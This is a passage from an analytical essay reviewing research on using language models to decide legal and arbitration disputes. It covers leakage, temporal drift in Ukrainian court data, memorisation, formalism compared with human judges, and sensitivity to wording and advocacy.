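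Both results depend on the language model's judgement of which phrases leaked, and in a check on 30 phrases it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. It flagged "unauthorised deduction from", for example, which is part of the name of a common type of claim and would appear on the claimant's own form. So some of the 56.1 probably comes from legitimate information, and some of the 61.6 may come from hints that the language model missed.

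A leak can also be as simple as the answer appearing in the text. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) found that Dutch judgments and advisory opinions state which they are, so a keyword search could tell them apart 96% of the time. Nine language models scored 99% or more on the same task. When Ovcharov blanked out the identifying words, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed.

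### Ukrainian courts before and after the invasion

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports the most detailed test by date, using 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions. Ovcharov divided them into three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, which began with Russia's annexation of Crimea and included a judicial reform in 2017; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion, when martial law changed court procedure. The models read the facts and predicted whether the court granted the claim in full, in part or not at all. Within each period, Ovcharov reserved the earliest 80% of decisions for training and the latest 10% for testing.

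Ovcharov trained four versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that is tiny by current standards. Two were general versions, a base one with 278 million parameters and a large one with 560 million. The other two were variants of these that had already been trained on a large collection of legal texts. Ovcharov trained each version on one period at a time, then tested it on all three. The table shows macro-F1 for the two general versions. Random guessing would score about 33 if the three outcomes were equally common.

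| Model and training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| Base, 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| Base, 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| Large, 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| Large, 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| Large, 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The base model trained on pre-war decisions scores 67.2 on decisions from that period and 46.9 on decisions from 2022 onwards, a loss of 20.3 points. Some of this loss occurs because the later cases are harder. Even the base model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scores only 60.3 on them. Harder cases therefore account for about 6.9 points of the loss (67.2 − 60.3), and outdated training accounts for the other 13.4 (60.3 − 46.9). The large model loses 27.2 points, 9.1 from harder cases and 18.1 from outdated training. In both models,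 outdated training accounts for about two-thirds of the loss.

These figures are approximate because the paper gives two sets of scores for models tested on their own period, and the sets differ by up to 3 points. With the other set, the base model loses 17.5 points, of which 5.3 reflect harder cases and 12.2 reflect the wrong period, so the conclusion stays the same.

The mix of outcomes could also explain some of the loss. Ovcharov's collection has equal numbers of the three outcomes for the two later periods, but refusals make up only 28,000 of the 128,000 pre-war decisions. The pre-war base model's ability to recognise refusals fell by 21.8 points, the largest drop for any outcome. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for refusal under martial law, which is plausible, but a model that saw few refusals in training may also predict too few of them.

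There was no loss in the reverse direction. The base model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scored 69.3 on pre-war ones, slightly higher than the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov attributes this to the accumulation of legal language, since new statutes mostly add to old ones and recent judgments still refer to both.

This result also helps identify the kind of shift. If the war had reversed the correct outcome for the same facts, models trained on recent decisions would do badly on old ones. They don't, so despite the paper's title, most of the loss probably comes from unfamiliar facts and wording, not concept drift. An institution could reduce that kind of loss by adding recent awards to the training data. But models trained on recent decisions may still do badly on older disputes if the law itself has since reversed, as the English rule on unsigned changes did in 2018.

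Ovcharov's two legal variants lost only 11.2 (base) and 12.2 (large) points between the first period and the last, but they started low, at 49.1 and 54.2. The base variant ended at 37.9, below the 46.9 of the general base version. The large variant ended at 42.0, slightly above the 41.0 of the general large version.

A much simpler method beat all four neural models. It counts the words in a decision, gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and feeds the counts to a classifier. It scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 within the three periods, while no neural model got above 69 in any of them. One reason is that the neural models read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and their software breaks a Ukrainian legal term into three to five pieces. Another, which Ovcharov acknowledges, is that word counts can pick up explicit outcome phrases, so the 86.5 may be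 partly leakage. The word-count method was also no more durable than the neural models, losing 27.9 points between the first period and the last.

Few arbitration institutions will experience an invasion, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what they should expect. But ordinary legal reform may also be enough to make old patterns much less useful. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested how well the articles of law that Ukrainian courts had cited together in the past predict which ones they will cite together next. The score would be 1 if the right article always came first in the ranking and 0.5 if it always came second. It stayed at about 0.40 for criminal procedure but fell from 0.35 to 0.15 for civil law, a fall that coincided with the 2017 reform.

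### Retraining in date order

As a remedy, Ovcharov took the models trained on pre-war decisions and trained them further on decisions from 2014–2021 and then 2022–2026. The large model's score on the latest decisions rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and its score on pre-war decisions rose slightly, from 70.1 to 71.9. When trained in the opposite order, it lost 12.2 points on the latest decisions. Ovcharov ran these experiments only once or twice per model and didn't test a model trained on all three periods shuffled together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the order and how much from having three times the data.

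Santosh and colleagues had made that comparison two years earlier. Only one of their six tasks was to predict a court's decision, in this case which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. They trained models on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019. A model trained on the more recent half of the training cases had a macro-F1 of 52.3, compared with 47.7 for one trained on the same number of older cases. Training on both halves gave 53.3 with the cases shuffled and slightly less, 52.4, with them in date order, apparently because the model then gave too much weight to the latest cases. Scores varied by several points between runs, so none of these differences is reliable on its own, but recent training data gave higher scores than old data on all six tasks.

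Santosh and colleagues then tried to stop the model from forgetting. One method mixes stored older cases into each round of training. The other penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier cases. On the 2017–2019 test, these methods raised the score for violations to about 56. But a single cut-off date can coincide with an unusual event, so they also ran a rolling test. For each year, they trained on everything up to that year and tested on the next. On this test, the two methods beat ordinary shuffled training by only 0.4 and 1.4 points.

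An arbitration institution should probably prefer the rolling test, because it mirrors how developers would update a real system and doesn't depend on one unusually easy or hard year. The Ukrainian study could benefit from a similar test, since Ovcharov deliberately placed both cut-offs at the start of a national crisis.

### Moving a model to another country

Ovcharov also used a collection of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French and Italian. A base model trained only on Swiss decisions scored between 32.6 and 35.7 on Ukrainian ones, even though Ovcharov had dropped partial wins, leaving only two outcomes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33 when two outcomes are equally common.

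The model scored only 49.4 on Swiss decisions, so its result on Ukrainian ones doesn't show that Swiss legal patterns are useless in Ukraine. According to Zambrano's review, about 77% of the cases in a Swiss collection of this kind have the same outcome, so always giving the more common answer would score about 44. The model had therefore learned little about Swiss law that it could have applied elsewhere. The Swiss and Ukrainian decisions also differed in language and level of court, as well as in law. In the opposite direction, a model that scored 77.9 on Ukrainian decisions scored 45.4 on Swiss ones, which is again close to the score for always giving the same answer.

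Swiss data were more useful as preparation. When the base model learned from Swiss decisions and then from pre-war Ukrainian ones, it gained 4.2 points on pre-war decisions, 9.8 on those from the middle period and 3.2 on the latest. It still lost 21.3 points between the first period and the last, about as much as before. A New Hampshire institution with few awards might benefit from training on decisions from other states first, but it would still need recent ones from New Hampshire.

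The task can change between courts. In Multi-Legal-Bench, Ovcharov also asked nine language models to predict the outcomes of French cases from the facts. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common of the seven outcomes. The models had to answer without extended reasoning and saw at most 3,000 characters of the facts, so they could probably do better. The task is also unusual because 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and doesn't retry the facts. Appeals over arbitration awards are similar. A model that learned from court rulings on whether to set awards aside would know when courts let an award stand rather than who should have won.

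### Whose pattern the model learns

Judges in the same country and the same year also differ. Zambrano studied this with 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, an area in which the law lists considerations but doesn't rank them. A language model turned each judgment into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for. Zambrano then trained separate models on the rulings of 13 busy judges, and a general model on the rulings of everyone else. (French law makes it a crime to profile judges by name, so the judges appear under invented ones.)

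According to Zambrano's abstract, the judge-specific models were consistently more accurate than the general model, with macro-F1 of up to 92.9 compared with 82.6. The detailed results are more mixed. In the first run with one of the methods, the general model scored 78.7 and the 13 judge-specific models scored between 76.2 and 87.0. Four of them scored below the general model in that run, and two did in the second.

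The differences are also hard to interpret. Each judge's test set had only 62 to 165 rulings. The model that scored highest in both of those runs was right on about 90% of 63 rulings in the first, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Each model was also tested on a different judge's rulings, so a judge with many easy cases would raise that model's score. Each child counts as a separate ruling, so if the random split put siblings in both the training and test sets, the training data may have included some of the answers.

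Still, most of the judge-specific models did better than the general one, even though they had a few hundred training examples each and it had thousands. Zambrano also reports that the patterns they learned didn't transfer to other judges. Together with the 65% accuracy that Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling got from judges' surnames alone, this is reasonable evidence that part of what a model learns from decisions is who made them.

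This could matter more in arbitration than in court, because the parties choose their arbitrator. A construction firm may want an engineer who reads contracts strictly, and a bakery may want a retired judge known for fairness. A model trained on all of an institution's awards would give both of them a mix of its past arbitrators' approaches. The arbitrators who decided the most cases would influence the model most, like the 13 judges who made 37% of the rulings in Zambrano's collection. An institution could instead train a model on one respected arbitrator's awards, but few arbitrators have decided hundreds of similar disputes.

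### Language models and decisions after their training

The models in the Ukrainian, Swiss and French custody experiments are far weaker than today's language models. The natural test for a language model is to give it cases that a court decided after its training data end, so that it can't have read the decisions. Such tests are still rare and small.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on 22 freedom of expression cases that the European Court of Human Rights had published from April 2025 onwards. The model was right in 77% or 82% of the cases, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%, so the model did better by one case at most. Its training data run to the end of August 2025, so it may have seen some of the rulings. It was also given the court's own account of the facts and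 a list of the precedents that the court went on to cite, both of which could hint at the outcome.

Twenty-two cases are too few to show whether GPT-5.4 predicts well or badly, but the experiment's results on reasoning are more useful. Law students rated how fully each answer covered the steps that the court itself follows. When the prompt included an expert's description of those steps, the average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the model got one more case wrong. An AI arbitrator's draft award may likewise be more thorough without being more accurate.

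*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on 115 questions about statutes that had changed after the models' training ended. On its own, ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21 out of 1 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law. When a search system supplied passages from an up-to-date collection of statutes, scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.88. Scores with ordinary web search were lower, at 0.25 to 0.67. The test used questions about statutes rather than whole disputes, but the results support giving an AI arbitrator the current law instead of relying on its memory.

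However, a language model may also apply a new law to an old dispute. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples drawn from 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The models received the facts and claims and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. The researchers then compared their answers with the provisions the judges had cited. Every model scored above 70% when the new code governed the case and below 25% when an older statute did.

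The main problem was that the models mostly failed to use what they knew about the law when deciding a case. They were right 88% to 100% of the time when asked whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute, and more than 80% of the time on the rules about which version governs. Hints about checking the timing helped some models much more than others. On old-law cases, a mild hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 only from about 2% to about 11%. Newer models may do better, but neither more reasoning effort nor higher scores on general reasoning tests reliably went with better results.

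Arbitration often concerns contracts that are several years old, so this error could be common. Suppose a Californian builder brings a claim in 2027 under a contract from 2025. The new act on construction payments doesn't cover that contract, but a language model might apply the act's 30-day deadline anyway. A classifier trained on old awards would tend to make the opposite mistake and apply the old rules to a 2026 contract. An institution that tests its system by award date could miss both errors, because awards from 2027 will involve contracts from before and after the change. It should also report results by contract date.

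### Remembering famous cases

Raina and colleagues noticed in early trials that language models had memorised court decisions, especially much-discussed ones, so they switched to recent decisions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that had to predict, using only information from before the ruling, whether Joyce Hargress would win a 2018 appeal over disability benefits. It correctly gave her no chance, but it used records from after the decision. With those records blocked, its estimate was 15%. Both estimates favoured the correct outcome, but the model's certainty came from information about the result. On average, legal prediction had less of this kind of leakage than the other tasks in the paper, because the models mostly relied on older precedents and the history of the case.

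*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured memory more directly. In its test, a model is given a passage from a US judgment and picks the holding of the cited case from five options. Even with only the citation and no passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the strongest models can match many cases to their holdings from memory.

The models can recognise the cases but may not depend on doing so. When the researchers replaced the names and citations with invented ones, as *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* had done, the score of one model, Jev 1.14, fell from 78.8% to 77.1%. But a model may recognise a famous case from its facts, so the small drop doesn't completely rule out reliance on memory.

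In Multi-Legal-Bench, Ovcharov tested for memorization without changing names, by comparing nine models' scores on decisions from before 2024 and from 2025 onwards. All nine did slightly worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were the reason, the drop should be largest for models whose training ended before 2025. Two models' training certainly ended before then, and they lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, no more than the rest. This suggests that memory added little to the scores on these mostly obscure decisions. However, most of the tasks involved sorting documents, for example by type of court, which a model can do by reading a decision, with little need to remember it.

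### What court decisions can show about confidential awards

The court studies are most useful to an arbitration institution as a guide to testing. An institution with enough awards could train a model on each period, test it on all the others and separate the effect of harder cases from that of outdated training, as with the Ukrainian scores. Watson and colleagues had to use judgments because they couldn't get the forms that claimants and employers file before a hearing. An institution already has the parties' submissions and could train and test its system on those instead. This would remove the main source of leaked outcomes, because no arbitrator has shaped the submissions to fit the result.

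The numbers from these court tests don't apply to arbitration. Ovcharov had at least 100,000 training decisions for each period, and most arbitral institutions have far fewer awards on one subject. They would also struggle to measure a decline in accuracy, because with 150 test awards Hoeffding's margin is 11 points, and even a 13-point rise in the error rate would barely exceed it. Court data also can't show how much arbitrators differ from one another, or how quickly their habits change when no appeal court corrects them and they can't read each other's awards.

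A language model may do well on well-known judgments partly because they were in its training data. Its score on court decisions could therefore overstate how well it would do in confidential arbitration, where awards are not published. Sports and investor-state tribunals publish many of their awards, so outside researchers could use those for a closer test. They would need to choose awards issued after the model's training data ends and give the model the parties' submissions wherever the tribunal has released them.

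## Language models compared with human judges on the same case

Court records show how a case ended, but not how the same judges would have decided it if one fact had been different. To find out, researchers can write several versions of a case file that differ in only one or two features, give each judge one version at random and compare the decisions. They can then give a language model the same versions and see whether the same features affect its decisions.

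A researcher could write four versions of the bakery case, in what is called a 2×2 design. In two versions the owner is a widow who has put all her savings into the shop, and in the other two it is a chain with forty branches. Each owner appears once with a precedent that helps the builder and once with a precedent that doesn't. If the builder wins 70% of the time with the helpful precedent and 40% of the time with the other one, the helpful precedent raises the builder's win rate by 30 percentage points. Comparing the same decisions by owner shows the effect of sympathy, which should be zero if the arbitrator follows the law of waiver.

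### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used this design with a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. They wrote briefs that focused on one easily understandable issue of law and gave each of the 32 participating US federal judges 55 minutes. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

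Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved like the model in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call the model a formalist judge, one that applies the stated rule regardless of sympathy or the fairness of the result.

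The judges and the model worked from the same material, which made the comparison fairly even. Rapoport and a federal judge, commenting on the study in 2025, list this material as a set of facts, briefs, a summarised lower court opinion and a summarised statute. But 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31) is a small sample. With about 16 judges per defendant, the margin of error on a difference between the two groups is roughly 30 points either way. The effect of sympathy was therefore probably real, but it could have been anywhere from 15 to 75 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point effect of precedent. Researchers can measure GPT-4o's behaviour much more precisely by running it hundreds of times, but the results can't be generalised to other models because every run uses the same system.

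GPT-4o may also have been wrong to give the precedent so much weight. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose a weak one, and a good lawyer might have given it little weight. If an arbitration institution puts past awards into the instructions of a model that behaves like GPT-4o, the model may treat them as more binding than they are.

### A car accident and two possible laws

A later experiment had a clearer right answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which the main issue was which state's law applied. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the repeat with a language model, describes the set-up. Some participants were told to decide as a judge in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident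 happened. Others were told to decide as a judge in South Dakota, where a more flexible standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. On these facts, that was the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, so there were eight versions of the case.

The judges followed the law in 52% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did.

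Two habits may explain part of this. Spamann and Klerman (2023) report in a summary of the experiment that judges who should have applied the flexible standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted in an early version of the paper that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always chose the more generous law would be right only when that law applied.

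Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 and several other models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. The Czech trade publication Computertrends gives the scores in its article *AI jako soudce*.

| Decision-maker | Released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
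| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |

Not every language model follows rules strictly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better than the judges, while its GPT-5, released four months later, made no mistakes. The four highest-scoring models were the only ones of the seven that reason at length before they answer.

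GPT-5 answered correctly under both Wyoming and South Dakota law, even though the same facts called for different answers, which is encouraging for an institution that handles disputes under several laws. But all eight cases were versions of one accident, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a perfect score on eight unrelated disputes would be, however many times the researchers run each version. GPT-5 may also have read about the original experiment, which was published three years before the model was released.

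### Accurate or merely rigid

These results could mean that the models are better at applying the law. About half of the judges in the accident case applied the wrong law, even though they had plenty of time and realistic materials. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that some of the judges had made factual or legal errors. Two businesses that have agreed to arbitrate under New Hampshire law presumably want an arbitrator who applies it.

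Posner and Saran lean toward the other reading, that the models can't depart from a rule when it leads to a bad result. According to Computertrends, they argue that the judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because people can deviate from strict rules that would lead to bad decisions. When the law is a flexible standard, apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate attempt to avoid an unjust outcome. In the lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

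The accident experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because the experimenters counted all departures from the law alike, whatever the judge's motive. The judges' tendency to use the older rule in South Dakota looks more like habit or error than mercy. Awarding full compensation to an injured person despite a cap is easier to see as an attempt at justice. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party in this experiment, so the evidence that judges bend the law for deserving people comes mainly from the 32 who decided the war crimes appeal.

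The waiver rule that helps the bakery's builder is a reason to take the second reading seriously, because a tribunal that enforced every clause as written would never have developed it. Arbitrators don't make law the way courts do, so the law would be harmed less if they all became formalists than if judges did. But a party whose dispute the drafters of a rule never imagined could still lose because of the rule's wording, with almost no chance of an appeal.

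*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested more directly how people and models handle conflicts between rules and justice. Its six experiments, which produced about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases, compared GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

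So the models could depart from a rule, but only by abandoning it entirely, which makes the wording of an arbitration clause important. A clause that calls for a decision "under New Hampshire law" might produce the strict result, and one that calls for fairness might produce an award that ignores the contract. Many parties probably want something in between, in which the contract governs unless the result would be outrageous. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less formalist, but they stayed far more rigid than people. The effect of the prediction prompt suggests that the models can partly predict how judges really behave but don't use that information when asked to decide.

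Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents had little effect in these experiments. This seems to conflict with the war crimes study, in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Perhaps precedent adds little when a model already has a clear rule to follow, but the two studies used different cases and nobody has tested that explanation. An institution would have to test how strongly precedent affects its own system.

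The benchmark *JusticeAxis* (October 2026) treats good judgment as a point between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion. It scores models against three reference answers written by lawyers, and reports that small and large models fail in different ways. It covers only criminal cases, which parties can't normally send to arbitration. A similar benchmark for contract disputes would let an institution measure whether an update had made its system too strict or too loose, which an accuracy score might not reveal.

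### Stated reasons and real ones

Posner's lecture suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of a decision but not the motives or institutional pressures that influenced it. The war crimes experiment supports this account of judges. The defendant's characteristics seem to have affected the decisions, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned them and discussed only the precedent, other legal considerations and policy. A model trained to write opinions like these would learn to discuss precedent, and might well learn to decide by it too.

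A classifier trained only on facts and outcomes could learn preferences that arbitrators don't state. If arbitrators tend to favour struggling small businesses, the outcomes will reflect this even though the written reasons don't, and the classifier can learn it from the description of the parties. It would then predict human arbitrators' decisions better than a formalist language model does, but partly by copying a preference that the arbitrators wouldn't defend in writing. As with Bench-Capon's networks, an ordinary held-out test could miss the difference, which would appear only when a sympathetic owner had a weak legal case.

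Posner also said that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. The same is true of human arbitrators, so a human with a hidden preference is not obviously better than a model with one. But an institution can run a model again with the owner's circumstances changed and see whether the award changes, which it can't do with a human arbitrator, who would remember the first version.

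Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's, and they discuss both the benefits and the drawbacks of this consistency. Suppose 60 out of 100 arbitrators would find that one earlier payment waives the signature requirement, and 40 would not. An owner who goes to a randomly chosen arbitrator has a 40% chance of winning. A model that always sides with the majority would rule against every such owner. Similar owners would get the same treatment, but if the majority is wrong, all of the awards would be wrong too.

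When a dispute could go either way, Posner prefers that a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". The chance to argue matters less in arbitration, because the award is confidential and usually final.

### What counts as reasonable

Contract law often uses a standard of reasonableness instead of a fixed number. The storeroom dispute could raise several questions about what is reasonable, including how quickly the owner should have objected to the bill. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 500 people and to 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. One was about the reasonable amount of unexpected extra costs in a $10,000 building contract, and another was about the reasonable length of a delay to a construction project.

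About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the other half the ideal amount. The models were asked only what was reasonable. Each model answered each question 20 times, starting afresh each time, for about 13,000 answers in all. The researchers compared the spread of the answers because these questions have no single correct answer.

The models' answers differed statistically from people's but often fell within the range that people gave. The models' answers also varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In an invented example, people might put reasonable extras on a $10,000 contract anywhere between $300 and $2,000, while a model answers $1,000 every time. The models also tended to favour the government and companies, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues describe these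 last two findings as suggestive and call for more systematic research.

A tendency to favour companies would worry a homeowner in a dispute with a large contractor. But the experiment differed from an actual arbitration, because the models got no facts about any particular dispute and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. An AI arbitrator would be given facts, such as that the bakery's owner had watched the work for three weeks, and could explain why they mattered. This might reduce the differences from human judgment or only make them harder to see.

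Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, is more optimistic. Arbel ran what amounts to a randomised trial on language models, treating thousands of sessions as if they were separate people. In a negligence scenario, for instance, Arbel told some sessions that a precaution was common practice and others that it was rare. Across three studies with more than 10,000 simulated judgments, some models responded to the same cues as people did. When deciding whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to social norms than to economic efficiency, although the textbook account puts efficiency first. They also reproduced lay people's rather formalistic view of contracts.

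This is better evidence of generalisation than a matching average would be, because it shows that a model's answers change for the same reasons as people's. But Arbel also found that the models often weighted the factors differently than people did. The weights decide the outcome when familiar factors conflict, as they do with the email that came with the payment for the window.

### Choosing a model

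Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator may be choosing an attitude to contracts without knowing it. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, that collected 158,388 decisions from five AI systems. The models advised someone who had promised to do one job and then received a more profitable offer. If that person broke the contract, damages would fully compensate the other side. Some legal scholars regard such a breach as efficient and unobjectionable, while others think people should keep a promise even when paying damages would be cheaper.

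GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so their recommendations may have differed because their developers had trained them to observe different norms.

Instructions also had unpredictable effects. When told to act as the client's lawyer, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 recommended it 100% of the time with or without the instruction. A clause that fixed the damages in advance made breach more acceptable to the models by 8.9 points on average, and such clauses also make breach more acceptable to people.

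The study is a working paper from Filevine, the legal software company where Rizner works. It is about advice on whether to break a promise, while an arbitrator has to decide what follows from a breach that has already happened. Two models that give different advice might still calculate the same damages. Their disagreement would matter more if the contract let the arbitrator consider good faith, or if the owner claimed that the builder had deliberately left for a better-paid job.

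The 26 models in the reasonableness study varied less than people, but these five varied widely. Both results can be true because a model can give nearly the same answer every time and still differ from another model that is just as consistent. How much models agree with each other probably also depends on the question.

Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI to help decide a dispute should name a "model of record" in advance. That would prevent them from arguing about the choice once they know which model favours whom. But it could cause problems in long contracts. If a builder and an owner name a model in 2026 and have a dispute in 2031, the developer may no longer offer that model, and its successor may rule differently on broken promises.

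### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". In an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Newsom describes this as the basis for "a modest proposal" on how courts interpret words and phrases. The answer did not determine the outcome. Other lawyers and scholars have gone further. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write the opinions.

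In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that these experiments leave two gaps. One is the reliability gap, which is that small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse the answer. They re-examined their opponents' examples and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. They compare such an experiment to a consumer survey in which the interviewer questions only one person and makes up the questions on the spot.

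Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, what they call the epistemic gap would remain, because nobody has shown that the model's predictions of text correspond to how the relevant people use the words. Stable answers could still measure the wrong thing, as would a rigorous survey that asked cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that a decision was principled, since the experiments show that a model can write a persuasive opinion without doing the legal reasoning.

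Those who favour using models for interpretation reply that the alternatives are worse or cost more. Arbel points out that judges who announce what a reasonable person would think often rely on their own intuitions, and cites an estimate of $65,000 for a single government survey. Models don't have to be perfect to improve on these alternatives. Arbel and Hoffman similarly argue that models are good enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. Their later experiment with deleted contract terms, in which models did much better than lawyers, partly answers the epistemic objection, because it compared the models' answers with what the parties had actually agreed.

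The supporters also stop short of saying that language models should replace judges. Newsom, who first thought the idea of using them ludicrous, has moved only to a "pretty firm 'maybe'" about their usefulness. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, the speakers at a Harvard event, including Newsom, agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter of a dispute, though several thought them useful for other legal work. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman propose better interfaces to guard against uncritical reliance on AI.

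The reliability gap is the easier one for an arbitration institution to deal with. The institution can write the bakery question in twenty equally fair ways and run them all. If the builder wins under eleven wordings and loses under nine, the dispute should go to a human. A single run would not reveal that split, so a party who receives one award has no way of knowing about it.

### Sensitivity to advocacy

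The prompt also includes the parties' submissions, which each side writes to win. An arbitrator should be open to persuasion, because hearing both sides would otherwise be pointless. But a bakery shouldn't lose to a contractor just because the contractor could afford a better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed a way to measure how persuadable models are.

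The study started from 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The dissents are evidence that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Models of varying quality then wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judges. Because the facts and the law stay the same while the advocates change, a judge model that sides with the better advocate more often is more persuadable.

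Most earlier research on persuading language models used a single speaker. Suttle and Lillis tested models with and without an opposing speaker and found that the presence of an opponent changes how persuadable a model appears. Tests with a single speaker are therefore a poor guide to arbitration, where both sides argue. Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments, separated legal content from rhetoric and compared the models' responses with experts' ratings of the arguments.

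The choice of countries could also matter, because models' training data probably contains far more American law than Irish law. Suttle and Lillis suggest that a model might be harder to persuade where its own knowledge supports a firm answer, and easier where it has little relevant knowledge. Research they cite found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones, and that larger models and those that reason at length are harder to persuade. If this carries over to arbitration, skilled advocacy would have the most influence on the newest and least settled disputes, where nobody can show that the award was wrong.

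An institution could adapt the method without knowing the right answers. It could have the weaker submission rewritten to a professional standard, without adding facts or legal points, and run the dispute again. If the award changes, the quality of the writing decided it. An even easier test is to swap the order of the two submissions, which should not affect the award under any honest reading of the law.

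### From supplied rules to a whole new dispute

Most of these experiments contain less novelty than a difficult arbitration would. Eric Alston and William Lehr name three kinds of case that go beyond the information available to a judge (abstract in *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). In cases of novelty, social or technological change has produced facts that the law was not designed for. In cases of imprecision, the facts are settled but the legal standard is not precise enough to determine whether they meet it. In cases of incommensurability, the judge has to weigh considerations that have no common scale.

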